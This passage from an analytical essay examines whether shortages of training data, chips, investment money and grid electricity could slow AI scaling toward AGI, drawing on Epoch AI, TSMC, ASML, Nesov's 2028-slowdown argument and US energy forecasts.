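By a rough calculation, developers could run short of data as soon as 2028. Suppose a developer trains a model that year with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and has 200 trillion tokens of unique data, perhaps half of it text. Suppose also that the model uses only a thirtieth of its parameters for each token. Such sparse models learn more per FLOP than ordinary ones but need more data, ideally about 240 tokens for each parameter in use. If compute is 6 × parameters in use × tokens, the best choice is about 3.7 trillion parameters in use and 900 trillion tokens, which is 4.5 times the data the developer has.

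The developer can make up for a 4.5-fold data shortage by going through the data more than once and using a bigger model. With 2.1 passes through the data and 2.1 times as many parameters, the run uses the same compute, though less efficiently. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes work almost as well as fresh text, after which the benefit fades, so this shortage is manageable. At 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, however, by the same reasoning, the shortage is 15-fold and the run needs almost four passes, which leaves little room for further repetition.

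Some sceptics have expected a far larger shortage of data. Patel's *Will scaling work?* discussed an estimate that developers would need 100,000 times more data than they had. Such an estimate depends on a guess about how much compute human-level work requires, and it assumes that developers will keep using the same methods.

Models can add to the supply of training data by generating synthetic data. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance for about 3 percent of the training compute. But the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and imitating a teacher isn't a way to surpass it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that purely synthetic data often works less well than a mixture that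 includes human writing.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

When Patel discussed the data shortage, nearly all the researchers he talked to at big AI companies were confident that models could learn from their own attempts. They have largely been right about tasks that a program can check. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts become its training data, so the supply of data depends on good tasks and compute, not on how much people have written. The first reasoning models learned to work through problems step by step this way. Epoch AI estimates that they gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

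Ho and colleagues found that capability growth roughly doubled starting in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The change came several months before the first reasoning models, so they don't easily explain it. The method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

Reinforcement learning is also limited because a model that never succeeds at a task gets no reward to learn from. What a model learns on one kind of task also seems to carry over only partly to others, so developers may have to build practice tasks for many kinds of work.

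Models can also use more compute when they answer. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving when they spend far more compute on a task than they did in training. Ord warns that charts of these gains can mislead in the same way as the scaling laws, because each equal improvement takes many times more compute than the last. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that this might not matter if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. That is no longer hypothetical after the mathematical proofs of 2026, though few everyday tasks are worth $100,000.

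None of this makes models learn from as few examples as people do. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at this in recent years and thinks developers have mostly given them wider and better data. Needing so many examples is a serious obstacle to AGI under any definition that includes learning an unfamiliar job quickly.

Forethought answers that AI systems could take over AI research and discover a learning method that needs much less data. People learn from far less data than AI systems do, which is evidence that such a method exists. In the same essay, Forethought concedes that a lack of data could plausibly delay the automation of AI research. It also expects progress to slow once models surpass the best human examples, because developers would then have to create better data from scratch. This slowdown would be less of an obstacle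 to AGI than to more capable systems, since AGI only has to match people.

### Will new methods take over?

Optimists also point out that when one method has slowed down, another has usually replaced it. In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander collects wrong predictions that a trend was about to flatten. Early in 2026, for example, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons and forecast a slowdown, but the next model released contradicted the forecast.

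Alexander suggests a rule of thumb for trends that nobody understands, known as Lindy's law: expect them to last about as long again as they already have. In its usual form, the chance that something T years old lasts at least another t years is T/(T + t). Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies this to the wait for an invention as important as the transformer, which dates from 2017. The chance that it arrives within three years is

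1 − 9/(9 + 3) = 25 percent

So even someone who thinks that language models will never become AGI should take seriously the possibility that their successor is a few years away. But the same formula gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years. The estimate also depends heavily on which inventions count. If reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, were as important as transformers, the median wait would be two years instead of nine.

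One of Alexander's examples supports the sceptics. The airspeed record rose for decades as one type of engine replaced another, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six remaining problems, including generalization, continual learning, learning from little data and reliability, and argues that nobody can predict when basic research will solve them. Its claim that language models have made no progress on any of the six is too strong, because the ARC-AGI-3 results are hard to explain without some progress on generalization. But it is right that past successes don't guarantee another.

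If a new method appears, it may spread faster than the transformer did. Alexander notes that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have enough chips to try a promising idea at full scale almost immediately, even if they can't buy many more.

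## Chip manufacturing and the money to pay for chips

AI developers can buy more chips only if a small number of factories can make them and investors will pay for them. Either constraint could limit training compute long before physics does. The Nautilus essay on superhuman AI bases its case on the factories, arguing that the output of every component has to grow together. AI chips are a good test of this argument because they go through several stages of production, and a shortage at any stage holds up the rest.

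### From silicon wafer to AI chip

Nvidia and Google design AI chips but pay other companies to manufacture them. A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface and repeat this for dozens of layers. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which comes from hitting tiny droplets of molten tin with a laser. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that project patterns with EUV light.

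In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027, for a total of about 85, and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, for about 110. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reports that by October ASML expected its planned capacity to fall short of demand in both years and was investigating a further expansion.

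Most of the wafers come from TSMC in Taiwan, which makes more than 90 percent of the advanced logic chips in AI servers, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). (Logic chips calculate, while memory chips store data.) TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach high output. So if TSMC decided to build one today, it would reach high output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

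TSMC normally stops expanding a generation of chip technology once it reaches its target capacity. It is making an exception for its 3-nanometre generation, which many AI chips use, by adding three fabs. The one in Taiwan should start volume production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the second half, and one in Japan in 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting older equipment to 3-nanometre production. In July it raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, about 50 percent more than it spent in 2025.

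Finished chips then need packaging. TSMC mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a slab of silicon with very fine wiring, a process called CoWoS, because ordinary circuit boards can't carry enough connections between them. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with 260,000 planned by 2028. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that new packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. That is much faster than building a fab, but packaging is still in short supply. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed a competing technology that might take over some of the work.

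The memory beside the processor is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips connected by vertical wires. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* cites an analyst firm's forecast that HBM production would grow by 45 percent a year until 2028. A new plant takes about two years to build. SK Hynix, the leading producer, began building one in South Korea in April 2024 and started installing equipment in October 2025.

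Prices suggest that memory is very scarce. Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs), which had reached 86 percent. TSMC's was 67.7 percent. According to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of ASML's July call with investors, memory makers are responding with a large expansion, and ASML expects its sales of memory-making equipment to grow by more than 75 percent in 2026.

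The Nautilus essay is right that one stage can't grow alone, but all the stages have been growing. TSMC's packaging capacity was 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 and has grown about ninefold in three years. Under the plan for 2028, it would grow roughly 40 percent a year instead of doubling every year.

Some of the growth in AI chips also came from making fewer of other products, which can't continue for long. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already made up 66 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 22 percent for smartphones. If TSMC stopped making everything else, the category's output would rise by about half, and that could happen only once. After that, growth in AI computing would have to come from new fabs and more computing per wafer.

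### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year until 2030. At that rate the largest training run would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The researchers estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest training run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
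| Electricity, with training spread over several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency sets a minimum time for each training step, however many chips share the work. In each step, a batch of text passes through the model's layers one after another, and the next step can't begin until the program has corrected the parameters. Developers can put more text into each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra examples mostly lead to the same corrections as the rest. A training run of a few months can therefore fit only a limited number of useful steps.

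For chips, the researchers multiplied a series of estimates. They projected that TSMC would produce 10 to 37 million advanced wafers by 2030 and that about 20 percent would go into AI chips. They then assumed that one developer might own 10 to 40 percent of those chips, use most of them for training and run them for two to nine months. Their middle estimate was a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP on the equivalent of 100 million H100s. The range is wide because every input is uncertain.

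They concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, with electricity the first constraint to bind and chips the second. So far training compute has grown slightly faster than they assumed, about 5-fold a year since 2020. If the largest runs of late 2026 use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, reaching the forecast by the end of 2030 requires growth of

(2 × 10²⁹ / 3 × 10²⁷)^(1/4) ≈ 2.9-fold a year

This is close to the current growth in supply. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If capacity keeps growing at that rate and the largest training run keeps using the same share of it, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The forecast still looks reachable, but it no longer looks cautious.

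The study was less accurate about which stages of production would be tight. TSMC had announced that packaging capacity would grow by 60 percent a year through 2026, which would have meant about 87,000 wafers a month instead of the 130,000 now expected. The researchers thought wafers were unlikely to be the main limit, because the H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5 percent of TSMC's capacity for the relevant generation. By September 2026, TSMC's two most advanced generations were in short supply along with packaging, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). An analyst on TSMC's April call said the company's customers were calling wafers their biggest constraint.

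Wafer output is set to grow, but slowly. Epoch AI calculated from TSMC's past record that output might grow by 27 percent a year if investment grew by 50 percent a year. TSMC's budget for 2026 raises investment by almost exactly 50 percent. Even if output grew by 27 percent a year for several years, that would be far slower than the recent growth in AI computing, and better chips would have to make up the difference.

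The study did not settle whether anyone would want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on this. The follow-up, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, still finds growth until 2030 feasible, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not happen.

### The slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that money will run short first. He compares the computing systems behind successive generations of leading models:

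| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost | Training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The row for 2026 was also a projection when he wrote it, and it has held up well. Colossus 2 can now perform about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second.

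From 2022 to 2026 the computing power of these systems grew about 3.55-fold a year. Performance per dollar improved only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth came from spending. Between 2024 and 2026, costs rose about 2.35-fold a year, which accounts for roughly 70 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If costs kept rising at that rate, the 2030 system would cost $770 billion. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible but doubts anyone will pay $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

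If spending levels off, compute can grow only as fast as performance per dollar improves. With growth by a factor g each year, a tenfold increase takes 1/log₁₀(g) years:

- at 3.55-fold a year, 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 years
- at 1.4-fold a year, 1/0.146 ≈ 6.8 years

On this projection, compute grows about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but takes until about 2050 to grow another 2,000-fold.

Readers of *Slowdown After 2028* questioned the size of the slowdown. One pointed out that competition could cut Nvidia's profit margin. Nesov replied that profit makes up at most about 60 percent of a system's cost, so removing it all would bring only a one-off 2.6-fold gain and take 2.8 years off the 22. Another reader estimated compute growth from factories instead of budgets, multiplying the growth in chip production by the improvement in each chip and the growth in the share of chips that one training run uses.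 That share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must eventually stop contributing to growth. With production growing by 30 percent a year and chips improving by 20 percent, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take about five years. The two methods give similar answers from mostly different data, which makes the slowdown fairly believable if spending does level off.

These figures also cover only physical compute. If better methods still doubled efficiency every year, which is slower than most estimates of the recent pace, effective compute would grow 2.8-fold a year even at the slower rate of physical growth. A tenfold increase would then take about 2.2 years. But most algorithmic gains may depend on scale, so they might shrink too if physical compute grows more slowly.

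Nesov didn't claim that AGI is impossible, and his argument wouldn't support that claim, because it sets no maximum on compute. If AGI needed a thousand times more compute than the system of 2028, developers would have it after about 20 years of growth at 1.4-fold a year, instead of five or six at the old rate. The slowdown also matters only if the models of 2028 to 2030 fall short of AGI. He thought they might, partly because reinforcement learning could be bringing out abilities that models already had from pre-training. In one set of experiments, models without reinforcement learning overtook models with it once both had somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts at each problem. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make it less likely that this limits the best models, because it's hard to believe that a model with only pre-training would have found them in a few hundred random attempts.

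### Who pays for the chips

Companies are now borrowing heavily to pay for AI. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. A $140 billion training system is less than half of that, so the step to 2028 looks more affordable than it did when Nesov wrote. But the bonds also have to pay for computers that answer users' requests, and a $770 billion system would be much harder to afford. If its owner replaced it after five years and paid 5 percent interest, customers would have to bring in about $190 billion a year to cover those costs, before electricity and staff.

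The Bank of England warned that this borrowing adds to the risks in the global financial system, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the company's chips. The chip company records $10 billion in sales and the developer gets its computers, but no user of AI has paid for anything yet. If the developer runs out of money, the chip company loses its investment and a customer. On TSMC's July call, an analyst observed that TSMC's direct customers were funding demand for AI in this way. Wei answered that TSMC doesn't do so.

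Such arrangements make it hard to tell how much demand is real. Customers also exaggerate when they expect a shortage. Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", meaning that their combined forecasts come to more than the industry could use. TSMC therefore checks whether data centres are under construction, so that its chips don't end up in storage. It has still kept raising its revenue forecast. In April it expected 2026 revenue to grow by more than 30 percent, and in July by slightly more than 40 percent. In October it raised the figure to 44 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC has an interest in optimism, but it is also risking its own money on fabs that will take years to pay off.

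The Bank also said that share prices looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. If profits fall short, lenders could withdraw quickly and the slowdown might begin before 2028. This would show only that investors had misjudged how soon AI would become profitable. When the telecoms boom collapsed in 2001, many companies went bankrupt, but their fibre-optic cables later carried other companies' traffic. AI chips would not stay useful for as long, since newer ones soon do the same work more cheaply. The fabs, power connections and research would keep their value for longer than the chips.

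### China as a test case

China has plenty of electricity but few advanced chips, so it offers some evidence of what a chip shortage does to AI development. Export controls keep ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines there. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has to use manufacturing processes several years behind TSMC's and has only a small supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

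Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so its total output is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory gap should narrow to 11-fold as Chinese production grows, but the gap in computing per gigabyte should widen to 9-fold, which leaves Nvidia about 100-fold ahead. More memory alone wouldn't close the gap, because even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

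The difference is visible in data centres too. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Yet Chinese models are only months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If capability depended only on the size of the largest data centre, a 14-fold disadvantage would mean a lag of about 20 months at the recent growth rate of training compute.

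Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies have access to more chips than China makes. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep training on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, exported in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies can also rent American chips over the internet without any cap, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud*, and nobody has published how much they rent. Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

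Following is also easier than leading. A company that knows a method works can skip the failed experiments, and it can use distillation to copy abilities from better models. The comparison covers only models that the public can use, and American companies have stronger ones they haven't released. China's position shows that developers with far fewer chips can reach a given level of ability soon after the leaders, but not that the world would have made the same progress with a fourteenth of the chips, because somebody had to make the advances first. A chip shortage that slowed everybody down would be more serious, because there would be no leader to copy.

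## Electricity and grid capacity

Some sceptics expect the electricity grid to stop AI before a shortage of chips or money does. They may mean that a country can't generate enough electricity over a year, that it can't supply enough in the few hours when demand is highest, or that a new site has to wait too long for a connection. These are different problems, though people often treat them as one. For example, a country can have plenty of electricity over the year and still take five years to connect a data centre.

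### How much electricity data centres use

The largest AI data centres draw about a gigawatt. A site that drew this much all year would use

1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh)

The US generated 4,425 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), so the site would use about 0.2 percent of the country's electricity. The EIA expects generation to grow by 114 TWh in 2026, enough for 13 such sites. But each of the 100-gigawatt clusters that Aschenbrenner predicted would use 876 TWh a year, a fifth of US generation, so the Nautilus essay is right that building them would take changes far beyond the AI industry.

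The most detailed estimates for all US data centres together come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which works for the US Department of Energy. In the latest edition of its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of servers in use by the average power each one draws, then add storage, networking and cooling. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, covers the whole world in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The US Energy Information Administration looks much further ahead in *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026).

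| Source | What it covers | Recent use | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE, 2024 | US data centres | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | US data centres | 192 TWh in 2024 | 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521–843) |
| IEA, 2026 | All data centres worldwide | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| EIA, 2026 | US servers only, without cooling | | 446–818 TWh in 2050 |

The forecast 649 TWh would be 11.8 percent of US electricity, up from 4.7 percent in 2024. Official bodies disagree widely. In early 2025 the IEA forecast only about 430 TWh for US data centres in 2030. The forecast by Smith and colleagues for servers alone is about 425 TWh in 2030, nearly as much as the EIA's lowest figure for 2050.

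Past forecasts were often badly wrong. In 2016 Berkeley Lab predicted that data center electricity demand would stay flat, according to *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, an unofficial annotated comparison of its reports. Demand instead tripled between 2014 and 2023. Energi Media's *U.S. Electricity Generation Set to Rise as Solar and Battery Capacity Expand* reported that the EIA first forecast 1.1 percent growth in US power sector generation for 2026, but by November the agency expected 2.7 percent. Other forecasts were too high. Smith and colleagues found that market analysts had cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, partly because each chip is becoming larger and more powerful.

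On these figures, data centres would add 457 TWh to annual US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, or about 76 TWh each year. That is less than the growth in total generation in 2026, but Smith and colleagues calculate from industry forecasts that other demand will grow by 926 TWh over the same period. To supply everyone, annual generation would have to grow by about 230 TWh each year, twice the increase in 2026. That would be difficult, but any shortage would affect the whole economy, and AI companies can outbid most other customers.

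### Peak hours

Generation of 4,425 TWh a year averages about 505 gigawatts, but demand is much higher on a hot summer afternoon. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts data centre demand at 31 gigawatts in 2025, or 4.1 percent of the summer peak, which implies a peak of about 760 gigawatts. The country needs enough power plants to meet that peak, and many of them stand idle for most of the year.

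Data centres run day and night, so they add to peak demand as well as average demand. The bank, which advises investors and may lean towards optimism, expects their share of peak demand to reach 8.5 percent in 2027. The EIA expects 72 gigawatts of new solar capacity over 2026 and 2027. At a quarter of full output on average, these panels would generate about 158 TWh a year, as much as 18 one-gigawatt sites use. But they would generate nothing at night, when the sites still need power, so annual totals alone don't show whether supply is adequate.

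In 2022 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, expected summer peak demand to grow by 55 gigawatts over the following decade. It raised this ten-year forecast to 80 gigawatts in 2023, 132 in 2024 and 224 in NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*. New data centres account for most of the latest figure, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. Supply has not kept up. In a year, fossil-fuelled capacity fell by 21 gigawatts, while batteries, wind and solar added 23 gigawatts at peak hours. New capacity fell short of projections for the second year running.

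NERC expects several regions to face a high risk of shortages within five years, including Texas and the area served by PJM, the largest US grid operator. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator whose worst case has power cuts in PJM's area on more than 13 days a year. PJM plans for one such day in ten years. The consultancy Grid Strategies replies that NERC leaves out some nearly finished power plants and some possible imports, and that including them makes the outlook for several regions less dire.

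So far the shortage is a forecast. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports that NERC classed no region as high-risk for the summer of 2026, though analysts called this a reprieve. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner) reports that NERC classed none as high-risk for the following winter either. If supplies run short, grid operators can ask for emergency authority to make data centres switch to their backup generators. A shortage at peak hours would therefore interrupt AI companies for some hours a year, but if households lost power first, the political damage would be far greater than the interruption.

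### Waiting for a connection

The longest delays come from getting electricity to a particular site. A developer asks the local utility for a connection, and engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load. If they can't, somebody has to build new ones. According to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, developers in August 2026 were still seeking power for proposed US data centres with a combined demand of about 600 gigawatts, and had signed agreements with utilities for another 183 gigawatts.

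The 600 gigawatts is most of the country's peak demand, and nobody expects developers to build it all, because they often apply in several regions and go ahead only at the best site. Britain has the same problem. The engineering institution IET reports that Britain's 140 proposed data centres would need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand. Data centres also use only about half of the connection capacity they ask for, Smith and colleagues estimate, so an average demand of 74 gigawatts in 2030 would require 148 gigawatts of connections.

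New power plants also wait in queues to connect to the grid. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent, according to Berkeley Lab figures published by the American Public Power Association. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that the median wait had fallen from 5.5 years to 4.8 for plants that opened in the first half of 2026.

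Equipment is scarce too. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* gives waiting times of two to three years for transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, and five years for gas turbines. Business Report gives an average wait of more than three years for the large transformers that connect power plants. Goldman Sachs says a data centre usually takes only 18 to 24 months to build once it has its permits. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, but manufacturers are cautious about building factories for a boom that may not last.

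In a Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their area. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

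A local vote can stop a project in one town, but the developer may move to another. Most developers want to be near a city, though, which makes moving harder. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, counts 21 large AI data centres under construction in the US, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. If whole states also blocked projects, opposition could become a more serious limit than the supply of electrical transformers, which factories can increase.

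### Delays and cancellations so far

Of 110 data center projects due to open in 2025, 26 percent were late, according to Latitude Media. In February 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the projects due that year could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline found no sign of construction for up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. TechRepublic's *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* reports that developers in Georgia cancelled 6 gigawatts of large projects in three months of 2025, but that developers tend to announce two bigger projects for each one that fails.

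Electricity is only one cause of data center delays. Executives also blamed permits, local opposition and a shortage of skilled workers, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. OpenAI and Oracle said their own projects were on schedule. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported that by September the problems were threatening even well-known projects backed by big technology companies.

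Data centre capacity can grow quickly even when many projects open late, if the schedule is ambitious enough. Goldman Sachs expects only about 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, compared with 72 percent in the past. But US data centres added 6.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and 8.5 in 2025, and the bank expected them to add 13.7 in 2026 after allowing for delays. The IEA thinks bottlenecks have made the most aggressive global forecasts for the next few years less likely, but it has kept its central forecast, in which data centre demand worldwide doubles by 2030.

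### Ways round the grid

Developers will pay a lot to avoid waiting for power. Nesov estimated that a 2026 training system drawing roughly a gigawatt would cost $22–28 billion. If the computers last five years, each year they stand idle wastes about $5 billion. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, a year's electricity for the system (8.76 TWh) costs about $700 million, so doubling the price would add the equivalent of only about 14 percent of the computers' yearly cost.

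Many developers want to burn gas on site rather than wait for a grid connection. The first Colossus data centre in Memphis, built in 122 days, started up in 2024 on portable gas turbines because its grid connection wasn't ready. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects for US data centres, and the IEA's satellite tracking suggests that developers have started clearing land or building at about a fifth of the projects. Turbines break down and need maintenance, so a site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses. At an assumed $2,000 per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt site would pay $2.6–3.4 billion for its power plant. That is less than the cost of leaving the site idle for a year, but new customers for large turbines may have to wait five years. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply only 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

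Batteries are quicker to install, but they only store electricity. A battery that could run a one-gigawatt site for four hours could power it through most summer peaks, and would cost about $1 billion at an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour. Data centres need some batteries anyway, because the power an AI system draws can swing by more than half of the site's capacity within a second. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

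Using less power at the peak is cheaper still. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US power systems could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly use, equivalent to about 22 hours at full load. For a training system that costs $5 billion a year, that lost time would cost about $13 million. Smith and colleagues expect average data-centre demand to grow by less than 76 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with an estimated increase of 52 gigawatts. The Duke estimate leaves out the limits of local power lines, so it overstates what is possible in some places.

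Training suits this arrangement well because a developer can save the model's parameters, pause and resume later. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 chips by 25 percent for three hours while keeping it running. Regulators are beginning to reward such flexibility. According to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, they have approved a service in the central US under which large customers agree that the operator may sometimes cut their supply. Regional planners are working on similar schemes, though some analysts interviewed for *Power system plans to meet large-load demand miss near-term solutions* (Trabish, 2026) said that upgrading existing lines with newer technology would also add capacity quickly and cheaply.

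Developers can also split a training run between sites, because five one-gigawatt connections are easier to get than one five-gigawatt connection. Each site works on different text, and the sites then combine their corrections to the parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, one set of corrections is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A link that carries 10 terabits a second can send it in 1.6 seconds, and light takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through a fibre. That delay is tolerable if a training step takes 30 seconds. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on the same training runs. Splitting a run doesn't reduce the electricity it needs, but it makes the longest waits for a connection much less of an obstacle.

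Companies can build data centres abroad, in places that may be better able to supply the electricity. In 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. But the IEA reported that year that several jurisdictions had temporarily banned new data centres while grid operators worked through a backlog of requests. In 2026 it reported that data centres in conflict zones had been attacked.

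### What the grid would have to rule out

Electricity would make AGI infeasible only if AGI needed more power than anyone could ever supply, anywhere. Nobody has shown this, partly because nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. An easier question is how much power the largest planned training runs would need.

Nvidia's B300 chip performs about 4 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule. If cooling and other equipment take 30 percent of a site's power, and the chips reach 20 percent of their theoretical speed, a one-gigawatt site could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in four months. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 34 gigawatts with the same chips. That falls to about 9 gigawatts if energy efficiency improves by 40 percent a year for four years, or about 21 at the slower recent rate of 13 percent. Drawing 21 gigawatts for four months would use only 1.4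 percent of the electricity the US generates in a year. But 21 gigawatts is more than twice the capacity that US data centres added in 2025, so getting the grid connections in time would be hard.

If AGI requires a training run of that size, getting the power three years late would delay it. The delay could be longer if opposition spread, and investors might give up if it lasted long enough. This is a good reason to doubt the earliest forecasts, but a five-year wait for a turbine is little reason to doubt a forecast of AGI by 2045.

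### Training a model and running many copies

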